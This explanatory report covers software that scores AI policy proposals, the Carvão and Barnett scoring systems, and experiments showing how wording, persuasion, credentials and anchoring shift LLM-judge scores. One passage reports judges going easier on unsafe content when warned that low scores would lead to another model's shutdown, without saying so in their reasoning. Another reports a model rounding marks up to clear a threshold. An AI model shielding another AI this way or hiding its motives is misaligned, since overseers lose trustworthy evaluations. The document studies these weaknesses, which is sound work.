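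They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012, using 518 variables to predict default. Without regulation, the lender's model would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants who were not ethnic or racial minorities. Regulating it through a general summary cut the gap to 0.9 points, and a summary aimed at differences between the groups cut it almost to zero. Requiring a simple, fully transparent model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

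This test used real borrowers but a simulated lender and regulator. The approach also requires the regulator to know where the disagreement lies. German supervisors could have worked that out from the capital formula and examined the safest-looking loans first.

Blattner and colleagues also consider fining firms for bad results, such as excess defaults. Fines can help, but results arrive late and may reflect bad luck, so they recommend checking models before use as well.

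### Costs, aims and truth

Most of these results assume that the scorer knows how hard the score is to game and what the scored party wants, and can learn the true answer for at least some cases. A scorer of policies often has none of this information.

The difficulty of gaming a bill's score is partly political, so a scorer can't look it up the way a school can look up the price of a book. Adding an expiry date to a tax cut takes one line, but the sponsors risk a later Congress letting the cut end. Gaming is also easier for some proposers than for others. Dutch parties that have been through the CPB's process before understand its baseline better than newcomers do, so a higher pass mark would mainly hurt the newcomers.

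Language models could change these costs quickly. In the model at the start of this section, halving the cost of appearance would double b from 3 to 6, and auditing a quarter of cases would only bring it back to 3. People who follow a language model's advice may also behave differently from the calculating agents in the theory. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compares the two in five settings, including hiring, loans and public assistance.

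In these models, the scored party wants a high score or a pass. But the sponsors of Bush's tax cuts wanted an estimate of no more than $1.35 trillion and a law that would outlast that estimate, and three Dutch parties chose not to be scored. The theory also usually assumes that the scorer has honest aims. Blattner and colleagues allow the model's owner to have its own aims, but they assume a separate regulator to restrain it. In 2025, however, the Senate majority chose the baseline for scoring its own bill.

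The most serious problem is that the true answer isn't known. Blattner and colleagues could check who had repaid within two years, but a bill's cost estimate can't be checked that way. Without outcomes, a scorer has nothing reliable to train on, and an auditor can't tell whether proposals have improved or only look better. A scorer trained on expert ratings instead would learn to predict what experts approve of. Retraining might settle at a point where proposers write what the experts like and the scores match the experts' ratings, even if the policies would fail.

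## How is software used to score AI policy proposals today?

In 2026, two research teams published systems for scoring AI policy proposals. One, from a team based at Harvard, measures how closely a proposal's text matches a list of policy topics. The other, from a team at Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam, estimates how much less harmful people would find a story about AI if new rules were in force. Neither system uses evidence of what past policies achieved, and both teams warn users not to let the software make the decisions.

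### Matching a bill to a rubric

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to help legislators and analysts compare hundreds of AI bills. The method scores a text on five topics: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each topic has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and the five rubrics contain 31 criteria in total. In the safety rubric, for example, testing requirements count for 25 percent and whistleblower protection for 10 percent.

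To build the rubrics, the team collected 91 model policies, mostly American laws, bills and executive orders, and interviewed 24 experts for about half an hour each. It found the experts through its contacts and their referrals. The experts found the weights too abstract to criticize as numbers, so they commented on the items instead. The team set the weights by its own judgment, guided by the interviews and by how prominent each theme was in the model policies. One expert warned that rubrics with many lines might encourage lawmakers to intervene too much.

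To score a bill, the program cuts it into passages of 200 words, each overlapping the next by 50. An embedding model turns every passage and every rubric item into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares lists by cosine similarity. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two lists' vector lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), which each have a vector length of 5, the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, or 96 on the paper's scale. For each rubric item, the program keeps only the highest similarity to any passage in the bill.

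The table shows how the best matches produce an antitrust score for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union's law on large online platforms.

| Antitrust item | Weight | Best match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | 30% | 50.9 | 15.3 |
| Merger scrutiny | 20% | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| Enforcement capacity | 20% | 46.8 | 9.4 |
| Interoperability | 15% | 56.3 | 8.4 |
| Data access | 10% | 54.0 | 5.4 |
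| Exclusionary conduct | 5% | 52.6 | 2.6 |
| Antitrust score | | | 50.3 |

Carvão and colleagues kept the best match because an average over a long bill would hide a short but important provision. However, this lets a single passage raise the score of a whole document. They acknowledge this drawback but did not test other ways of combining the passages.

The result measures how much a text emphasizes a topic. It doesn't account for a provision's legal force or whether the provision promotes, restricts or exempts the thing it mentions, so a clause that requires safety tests and one that exempts companies from them could get similar scores. The method also doesn't measure how much a bill would reduce risk, which depends on funding and enforcement as well as the text, as several of the experts pointed out.

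Scores for different documents are hard to compare. The Colorado AI Act, which is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, scores 53.8 for antitrust. That is higher than the DMA's score and far higher than the 41.2 for the Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American antitrust law. This may be partly because the rubric describes competition in AI markets, which did not exist in 1890. A longer law also has more passages, and so more chances of a close match. Embedding models also tend to produce similarities near the middle of the scale, which the team accepts partly explains the narrow range of its scores.

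The ranking of topics within a document makes more sense. By the team's count, 73 of the 91 model policies scored highest on the topic the team had filed them under, but only 9 of the 20 safety policies did. Eight of the other safety policies scored highest on national security, whose rubric also covers cybersecurity. Three state laws appear twice in the data with different scores. One entry for California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gets 55.3 for safety and the other gets 43.9. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two files may contain different versions or parts of the law.

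As an outside test, the team classified 883 American government documents from AGORA, a Georgetown University database, by their highest-scoring topic. It then had two commercial language models do the same. All three put similar numbers of documents under antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but they divided documents between safety and national security differently. Similar totals don't show that all three put the same documents under each topic. The team also only spot-checked its classifications against the database's own tags.

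### Seven scores for the same law

Carvão and colleagues also asked six commercial language models to score five of the documents with the same rubrics. A score of 0 meant the text did not address an item, 50 meant moderate coverage, and 100 meant the item was a central focus with enforceable requirements. These were the scores for the DMA.

| Scorer | Antitrust | Civil and human rights | Safety and security | National security | Industrial policy |
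|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding method | 50.3 | 46.0 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 53.8 | 25.0 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 77.5 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.8 | 45.0 | 11.3 | 0 | 2.5 |

Carvão and colleagues conclude that the commercial models detect only the DMA's "headline category", while their own embedding method also detects its secondary provisions. The figures only partly support this. Gemini and Grok gave the DMA 100 for antitrust, but they also gave it a higher score for civil and human rights than the embedding method did. Their near-zero scores for industrial policy may be right, because the rubric for that topic covers job training, domestic manufacturing, computing capacity and energy.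 The embedding method gave the DMA 39 for industrial policy, but it also gave 36 to the Sherman Act, which contains no industrial policy. Similarly, all six commercial models gave the Colorado AI Act zero for antitrust.

No human expert scored the same documents, so the comparison can't show which scorer was right. The team says its method isn't superior just because its scores are more even. The commercial models were also at a disadvantage because the prompt included at most 35,000 characters of a bill, far less than the full DMA.

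The commercial models usually agreed on a document's main topic but not on how high to score it. For SB 53, their safety scores ranged from 50 to 78.8. With a pass mark of 60, the law would pass with four of the models and fail with DeepSeek, Kimi and the embedding method. For the AI part of the 2026 defence authorization act, they ranged from 19 with Grok to 55 with Gemini. A proposer who could choose the model could pick the one that gave the most favourable score, as a company can when choosing among rating agencies.

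Models disagree in a similar way on other texts. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) used three models to grade files that set rules for software agents. The models differed over how much credit to give for partial compliance, and no file got full marks from all three. Most bills partly meet most rubric items, so this kind of disagreement could affect a large share of a bill's score.

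Carvão and colleagues recommend commercial models for exploring a bill and methods like their own for formal scoring. Their public prototype, which they describe as illustrative, uses commercial models, so its scores don't come from the method in the paper. They have published the code for that method. They also warn that the tool can't replace expert legal or political judgment and say it is not meant to endorse proposals.

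### Rewriting a story under a new law

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built a system that projects how a policy would change a harm. They studied three harms from generative AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm, they used three stories that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study, each about 340 words long and set in the United States around 2029. Members of the public had read such stories and proposed remedies, like making news publishers check all their facts. They suggested 31 for political manipulation alone.

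OpenAI's model o3-mini rewrites each story as if a chosen set of remedies had become law. In one original story, a day labourer reads a fake article claiming that drinking pesticide causes weight loss, and he considers trying it. In a version rewritten under eight remedies, including fact-checking and lessons in digital literacy, the article carries a label about its use of AI. The labourer still finds provocative headlines appealing, but the story no longer mentions him trying the diet. The model makes up the law's effect as it writes, and the calculation uses no research on labels or lessons.

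The same model then acts as an LLM judge, a language model that scores a text against stated criteria. It rates each version from 1 to 5 for severity (how bad the harm is), magnitude (how many people it affects) and plausibility. The prompt includes an instruction to imagine a panel of five judges, including a venture capitalist, a worried parent and a professor. It also includes the false statement that the scores "directly trigger allocation of scarce interventions".

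The system combines the ratings with two other considerations:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the expected reduction in harm, averaged over the three stories. For each story, it is 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in magnitude. C is the sum of the remedies' costs, each of which the four researchers rated from 1 to 3. D is the remedies' average popularity, where popularity is the public's agreement rating (1 to 7) times its priority rating (1 to 3). The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. To make M, C and D comparable, the system first converts each to the number of standard deviations from its average over 1,000 random sets of remedies.

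Suppose an ambitious set of remedies scores 1 for harm reduction, 2 for cost and 0.5 for popularity, while a modest set scores −0.5, −1.5 and 1. With equal weights of one third, the ambitious set gets (1 − 2 + 0.5) / 3 = −0.17 and the modest set gets 0.67. If only harm reduction counts, the ambitious set scores higher, 1 to −0.5. Whoever sets the weights can therefore reverse the ranking without changing the stories or the ratings. Barnett and colleagues want users to state these weights openly at the start.

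### How well the model matches human ratings

According to the paper, M measures perceived harm reduction. The team chose o3-mini because its ratings came closest to those of ordinary people. On the test stories, its ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The human raters hardly agreed with one another. In the original data, six or seven people rated each of 234 stories, and their average agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The team therefore recruited 109 more people to rate 18 stories, with about 36 people per story, so that individual differences would largely cancel out in the average. The correlations show that the model can approximate a crowd's average opinion, even though individual ratings often differ widely.

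With only eighteen stories in the test, the true correlation for severity could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9. The formula also depends on the difference between two ratings, which is harder to estimate than either rating alone. If people misjudge which laws work, a model that matches their judgments perfectly will make the same mistakes.

Other research suggests caution in using o3-mini as a judge. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared how ten models and legal experts scored 120 excerpts for compliance with the EU AI Act. o3-mini agreed least with the experts, scoring above their median for 54.2 percent of the excerpts and below it for only 1.7 percent. This generosity would cancel out in Barnett and colleagues' formula if it raised the ratings before and after a policy equally. When Barnett and colleagues repeated some ratings with two Claude models, the raw ratings were lower,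 but the changes from the original story to the rewritten one were not significantly different.

### Searching for the best combination

A policy against political manipulation can include or omit each of 31 remedies, so there are 2³¹ possible policies, just over two billion. Nine of the remedies are legally or technically unworkable in the opinion of at least one researcher. When the system takes cost into account, it excludes those nine, which leaves about 4.2 million combinations. That is still far too many to test, since each one needs new stories and new ratings.

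The system therefore samples combinations of remedies with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. For political manipulation, it starts by scoring about 200 random combinations. Higher-scoring combinations are more likely to become "parents", which usually swap some remedies to produce new combinations. Each remedy then has a 3 percent chance of being switched in or out. The three best combinations always carry over to the next round, and the search stops when it no longer finds improvements. One run takes a couple of days and costs between $60 and $180.

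The table shows average results across the three harms for four choices of weights. The falls are in points on the 5-point scales.

| What counts | Number of remedies | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and popularity equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| All three, but mostly harm | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |

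One remedy reduced severity almost three quarters as much as eleven remedies together. This may be because a few well-chosen measures can achieve most of the reduction, or because the model writes a milder story whenever its prompt includes an enacted law, whatever the law does. Rewriting the stories under a deliberately useless law would help separate the two explanations.

The search isn't guaranteed to find the best combination, and repeated runs often ended with different ones. Two thirds of the recommended policies appeared only once. Barnett and colleagues see this variety as useful material for a debate. That is reasonable for a tool that suggests options, but the same inconsistency would be a serious flaw in a scorer that had to pick one winner.

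When cost had no weight, the search chose unworkable remedies in 67 percent of runs. For example, it chose a law against using AI to misrepresent the facts, which the researchers considered nonviable. They argue from this result that experts must remain part of the process. They also say that policymakers have not yet tried the method, that its recommendations need further review, and that they are "not advocating for a purely AI-based policy assessment".

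### What governments and legislatures use

Carvão and colleagues write that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to interpret and even score AI bills, but they cite no source for this. The official uses on record are more modest. The OECD's *Ulysses* (2026) reports that consultants in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies use AI to help write summaries of bills, which they then review. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* reports that New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for explanatory notes and that Estonia's prime minister has suggested that parliament use AI to check bills.

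Chile's Chamber of Deputies has described a tool that comes closer to evaluation. *Regulatory impact assistant* (2024), from an Inter-Parliamentary Union collection, sets out how a language model would comment on a bill's legal correctness and feasibility. The model would point out errors and contradictions without giving a score, and people would always have to validate its answers. The document is a design, so it doesn't show how much anyone has used the tool.

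Governments have gone further with existing regulations. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of the state's rules (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). Software from the startup Vulcan Technologies looks for rules that are redundant or that no statute authorizes, according to the magazine Reason. Agencies still have to approve any change. The Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* quotes someone comparing the software to a "research assistant".

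The software's effect is hard to isolate. Virginia had cut or streamlined 26.8 percent of its regulatory requirements before the order, according to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025). In its closing report, the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management gives a figure of 35 percent and says AI sped up the work. But agencies were also cutting rules by other means, so AI can't be credited with the whole increase.

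Youngkin's term has since ended. Under *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026), an order that applies from July 2026, officials decide on new rules. In the standard process, the state's budget department analyses a proposed rule's economic impact, a cabinet secretary makes a recommendation, and the governor's chief of staff or another designee approves or rejects the rule.

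As introduced in the Alabama senate in February, the *Agentic Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Review Act* (2026) would require every state agency to review all its rules with AI each quarter. The software would estimate each rule's costs and benefits and identify unnecessarily burdensome rules. To keep such a rule, staff would have to document its public benefits and explain why a less burdensome alternative would not be enough. The agency would also have to publish a yearly summary of the AI recommendations it accepted and rejected.

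This is weaker than a presumptive score, because an official would have to approve any rule change, and the bill forbids repealing a rule on AI analysis alone. But rejecting the software's analysis would take more work than accepting it, so an agency with hundreds of rules to review every three months might often accept it to save time. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence; state agencies required to perform quarterly AI-assisted review of rules* (2026) listed the House version as pending in committee, with its last action on February 26.

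## Can wording and packaging alone move an automated score?

The party being scored chooses the words that an LLM judge reads. Researchers measure how much wording affects the score with a rewording test, in which the judge scores versions of a text that differ only in wording. The main tests use mathematics answers, research papers or legal arguments, not policy proposals. Wording typically moves the average score by a few percent, which can change many decisions when scores are close to a pass mark.

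### Persuasion added to wrong answers

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasive language on mathematics because persuasion cannot make a wrong answer right. The researchers had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to questions from six problem sets, and asked 14 models to score each solution from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive language and asked again. The seven kinds they tried included flattery, pleas for sympathy, claims that an expert had approved the solution, and appeals to consistency, which suggest that the model has approved similar work before.

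Among the four judges in the paper's main results, the largest rise was 8 percent, when an appeal to consistency lifted GPT-3.5's average score on one problem set from 3.88 to 4.19. Such appeals raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, by an average of 3.55 percent. Scores fell in the other two, and the average rise across all 24 was 3.2 percent.

The omission matters more for the weaker techniques. The average rise of 0.89 percent for pleas for sympathy covers only the 7 combinations in which they raised scores. Across all 24, they lowered scores by about 1 percent on average. GPT-4o also gave lower scores on all six problem sets when a solution claimed that most people agreed with it.

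The judges' high scores for wrong solutions were a bigger problem than persuasion. Before anyone tried to sway them, these four judges gave wrong solutions average scores of between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. GPT-4o gave the lowest scores of the four and was also the hardest to sway. Some large models were easier to persuade than smaller ones from the same family, so size alone didn't protect against persuasion.

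Hwang and colleagues ran their further tests on a single judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. Combining two techniques raised its scores by as much as 10.6 percent. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning. They tried these two remedies on only one problem set, so the result shows only that a simple instruction can fail.

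### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

Those 14 judges are now old, and the mathematics answers had no author who stood to gain from a high score. Peer review is closer to policy scoring because authors want their papers accepted and reviewers already use language models to help them. Researchers have also tested more recent models on peer review.

For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in a confident style and in a cautious one, and told it not to change the claims, evidence or length. Two further versions imitated the English of native and non-native writers, without adding mistakes. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5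 as an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Average rating, confident | Average rating, cautious | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.2% | 0% |

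All six reviewers preferred the confident version more often than the cautious one. Some decisions changed by chance, because a model can rate the same paper differently each time. Gemini's repeated ratings of one paper typically varied by more than a point, which probably explains most of its reversals. Claude's varied by about half a point. When Claude compared native and non-native English, the reversals were nearly balanced, at 7.5 and 8.5 percent. A split of 21.0 to 2.8 percent is therefore far too lopsided to be due to chance.

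Native-sounding English made little difference to any of the model reviewers. To check that their rewriting was strong enough to reveal a bias toward it, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give style substantial weight. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native-sounding version almost seven times as often as the other version.

The 21 percent figure compares two extremes, and the models mainly penalized caution and rewarded boldness much less. The cautious versions also differed much more from the original papers. They had 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models rated the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges to confident papers lowered scores with all three models tested,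 while removing emphatic words clearly lowered scores only with Claude.

A reviewer could reasonably treat a hedged claim as a weaker claim. The cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on the team's automated check of factual consistency, the lowest of the four styles, so their substance may have changed slightly along with their tone. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores, because the checks showed that the content was largely intact. But any rewording test has this problem, and it is worse for policy, where changing "shall require" to "may require" changes the legal effect.

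If policy scorers have this bias, they will penalize honest proposers. Nobody knows exactly what a new AI law would do, so an honest proposal has to hedge its forecasts. A proposer who leaves out the doubts would score higher without promising anything different.

A judge that agrees with people can still favor confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human reviewers' scores better than any other model in the experiment, and slightly better than human reviewers matched one another. It also had the strongest preference for confident writing, at seven to one. The written reviews were also more favorable about a paper's methods, theory and contribution when its tone was confident, so a person reading them might not notice the effect of tone.

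### Small shifts and pass marks

Gemma3's average rating differed by 0.5 points between the two versions, slightly more than Claude's 0.4. But Gemma3's decisions almost never changed, because its ratings were far above the 4.5 threshold, while Claude's were close to it. A shift in scores changes more decisions when more of the scores are just below the threshold.

Suppose a policy proposal needs 60 points out of 100 to go forward. An increase of 3.55 percent, the average for successful appeals to consistency, would raise a score of 58 to 60.06. Any proposal that originally scored at least 57.95 would pass. If 1,000 proposals had scores spread evenly between 40 and 80, about 51 of them would move from failing to passing. If the scores were spread evenly between 50 and 70, about 103 would.

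The 3.55 percent comes from mathematics answers, so this example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. But the narrow spread is realistic, since most of the similarity scores that Carvão and colleagues calculated for AI policies lie between 40 and 65. Many documents would therefore score close to a pass mark in the middle of that range.

If every proposer gained the same 3.55 percent, the scorer could cancel the effect by raising the pass mark to 62.13. Proposers who wrote plainly would then need a better proposal than before to pass, just as deserving families had to buy extra books in the school admissions example.

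### When there is no right answer

Policy proposals, like hard legal cases, seldom have a single right answer, and a good judge should sometimes change its verdict after hearing a better argument. This differs from mathematics, where a wrong answer stays wrong however well someone defends it.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases, each time reading arguments by two different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if only the facts and the law mattered, every advocate would win about half the time.

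The stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63 percent to more than 90 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the harder judges to sway. When they judged, the stronger advocate usually won about 60 to 63 percent of the time.

The stronger advocates might have won by finding good points that the others missed, which would not be a flaw in the judge. To check, Suttle and Lillis also gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that real lawyers had made in each case. This should have helped the weaker advocates most, but the gap shrank only a little with most judges and grew with several. This suggests that much of the stronger advocates' advantage came from how they made their points, although that includes sound logic as well as style.

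A low figure isn't always a good sign either, because a judge that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will also split its verdicts evenly between advocates. For a policy scorer, the worry is that some of the advantage goes to whoever has the better writer, which may now mean the better language model.

### Names, consequences and earlier scores

A proposal also comes with information about who wrote it. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) used a language model to generate two fictitious CVs, one strong and one weak, for the first author of each of 500 research abstracts. Four models scored the abstracts on ten criteria, with and without a CV. In a separate test, they put the names of famous scientists on 1,000 abstracts.

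Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model, Llama3-8B, was the least affected, perhaps because it had less information about authors and institutions. All four models are now old. Part of the effect may also come from the method. Many scores were already at the maximum, so the researchers based their detailed results on rises among the lowest-scoring abstracts and falls among the highest-scoring ones. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average after almost any change to the prompt, which would exaggerate both effects.

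If policy scorers respond in the same way, a bill from an unknown citizens' group could score below the same bill from a well-known institute, even if neither tried to influence the score. A proposer who recruits a prestigious co-author purely to raise the score is gaming it.

Binding scores raise a different problem because the judge's input may reveal their consequences. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues had three models judge 1,520 AI responses, some safe and some harmful, and changed only one sentence in the judges' instructions. When that sentence warned that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model that wrote the responses, the judges became more lenient. In the worst case, their detection rate for unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30 percent.

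The judges never mentioned the warning in their written reasoning, so an official who checked it would have found nothing wrong. Gupta and colleagues tested consequences for another AI system, and judges might respond differently if the consequence were the rejection of a bill. Still, a binding score has consequences, and a truthful description of the task may reveal them to the judge. The judge could then score more leniently than it did during an advisory trial.

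Barnett and colleagues also tell their judge that its ratings have consequences. If this shifts the ratings more for severe harms than for mild ones, it would distort their estimates of harm reduction.

Legislators usually revise a bill several times, so a scorer may also see the score of an earlier draft. Numbers that people have already seen pull their later judgments toward them, an effect psychologists call anchoring bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise an LLM judge's independence in a similar way. A sponsor whose first draft scored well might therefore keep some of the benefit after weakening the bill.

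### The scorer's own wording

The scorer writes much of what the judge reads, including the rubric and instructions. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the answers the same and changed only how they presented the 5-point scale. When GPT-4o scored 2,780 responses, describing the marks from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 changed 23.6 percent of the scores. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18.2 percent.

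Adding a sample answer worth 5 points changed 45.5 percent of the scores, and the average change across the whole set was more than half a point. Some of those changes may be improvements, because a sample answer gives the judge useful information. Reversing the list adds no such information, but it changed 46.2 percent of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. More capable models were generally steadier.

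The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when one version of the question named the right answer and another named a wrong one. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 160 prompts about history, politics and science. The answers shifted towards the framing of the prompt, even on factual questions. Both studies concern answers rather than scores, but if an official mentions her opinion of a bill when asking a model to score it, the score could shift towards that opinion.

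A proposer normally can't alter any of this, but the scorer and the model owner could use it to game the score. For example, a scorer could try several reasonable versions of a rubric and keep the one that passes a favoured bill, without changing the bill itself. This would be like choosing a favourable budget baseline, except that the change could be as small as reordering five lines.

### Weak points of the two policy scorers

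None of these experiments tested a real policy scorer against real proposers, and the two teams that published such scorers report no test of this kind. We therefore have to infer from the scorers' design how they would respond to strategic framing.

A change of tone would probably have little effect on scores from Carvão and colleagues' embedding method. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a different embedding model to compare their rewritten papers with the originals, every style scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity. The rewording that changed a fifth of Claude's decisions barely lowered the similarity score.

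The method is much more vulnerable to added text, because it keeps only the best-matching passage for each rubric item. The Digital Markets Act scores 50.3 for antitrust. Market concentration counts for 30 percent of that score, and the law's best match for it is 50.9. If one added paragraph matched that item at 65, near the top of the range the team observed, the antitrust score would rise by 4.2 points to 54.5. Documents in the team's data have about 20 passages on average, so a score that averaged all passages would give the new paragraph only about a twentieth of the weight.

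Adding a passage can raise a proposal's best match but can't lower it, so a drafter who wants a high score has no reason to leave anything out. The added passage doesn't have to require anything of anyone. For example, the method could match a statement of purpose about market concentration, which has no legal force, as closely as a rule that breaks up a monopoly.

Exemptions are more troubling because they can raise a bill's safety score while weakening its protection. Adding an exemption for small developers would do this if nothing else in the bill matched the item on testing more closely. This becomes dangerous when somebody sets a pass mark for the score, which Carvão and colleagues present only as a measure of emphasis.

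The commercial language models behind the team's prototype have nearly the opposite weaknesses. A model that follows the team's scoring scale should be able to tell a duty from an exemption, but confident wording, persuasion and credentials influenced language-model judges in the experiments.

In Barnett and colleagues' system, the judge reads a story about life under the proposed policy, not the proposal itself, so flattery or a famous name in the proposal cannot directly affect the score. The policy's wording still matters because the model that rewrites the story works from it. One measure against unemployment, which appeared in half of the final policies, was that "News publishers should not replace journalists with AI". This describes the desired result but not how to achieve it. A model rewriting the story with that rule in force can hardly write about journalists losing their jobs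 to AI, whereas a retraining grant could succeed or fail in the story. Two policies with the same real effect might therefore score differently because one names an outcome and the other a method.

The search for the best combination shows that optimizing a proposal against a score can select unworkable measures. When cost had no weight, 67 percent of runs chose such measures. That figure is the average of 100 percent for sensationalism, 75 percent for political manipulation and 25 percent for unemployment, which had only one unworkable measure to choose from. For example, the search recommended that social media companies label every AI-generated post, although nobody can yet identify all of them.

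This result is partly built in, because the cost term also contained the ban on unworkable measures, so removing the term removed the ban. Without the ban, the search did not exclude unworkable measures, but the result does not show that it favoured them. For political manipulation, 9 of the 31 measures were unworkable, so a random choice of seven would include at least one about 94 percent of the time. A proposer who kept redrafting a bill with a language model until the bill's score stopped rising would be running a similar search, and anything the rubric left out, such as whether a court would uphold the law, would be left to chance.

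## What would make a scorer of AI policy proposals harder to game?

Following an invented AI bill from submission to decision shows where a proposer could gain points, and what it would cost to stop her.

Suppose a state legislature receives 400 AI bills a year and holds hearings only on those that score at least 60 out of 100 for reducing harm. A scoring office produces the scores with software that uses an LLM judge. A senator submits a bill requiring companies that spend more than $100 million training an AI model to have outsiders test it before release. The opening pages promise decisive protection for every family in the state. Section 9 exempts companies with fewer than 500 employees. Section 11 permanently shields a company from lawsuits over its models once the company has passed a single test, even though the testing requirement ends after five years. As submitted, the bill scores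 62, which is enough for a hearing.

### Scoring a list instead of the prose

The judge read the whole text, including the promises to families. A drafting office independent of the senator and the scorer could instead restate the bill as a short list, and the judge would see only that list.

| Type | Content of the bill |
|---|---|
| Duty | Companies that spend over $100 million training a model must have outsiders test it before release |
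| Exemption | Companies with fewer than 500 employees |
| Exemption | No lawsuits over a company's models once it has passed one test |
| Dates | Testing runs from 2028 to 2032; the bar on lawsuits has no end date |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can fine a company up to $1 million; no money for inspectors |

The list leaves out the promises and the senator's name. It also labels the exemptions, so a scorer can count them against the bill. The embedding method of Carvão and colleagues might instead give the bill credit for them.

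The evidence for restatement is indirect. The closest is in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which used a language model to audit research packaged for software to read. In 17 of 23 cases, the model rounded its average mark up just far enough to clear the acceptance threshold. It also identified one kind of planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the relevant mark as far as the rubric required. The paper suggests that models should list what they find and a fixed rule should calculate the verdict. For the senator's bill, the model would identify section 11 and a published formula would deduct the points.

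Splitting the rubric into many small parts may not help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using language models to grade open-ended work, including student essays and biology answers. A single plain rubric reduced grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, while splitting the criteria into weighted sub-criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. The models are now old, and none graded a law. The result is still a reason to give the judge the whole list at once, unless a trial on real bills shows that marking each entry separately is more accurate.

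The main objection to restatement is that it moves discretion from the senator to the drafter. Suppose 20 companies spend enough on training to fall under the bill, and 14 of them have fewer than 500 employees. A drafter could write that the bill exempts "companies with fewer than 500 employees" or that it exempts "14 of the 20 companies". Both descriptions are true, but the judge might give the bill a lower score after reading the count. A drafter who dislikes a bill could therefore try to lower its score without writing anything false.

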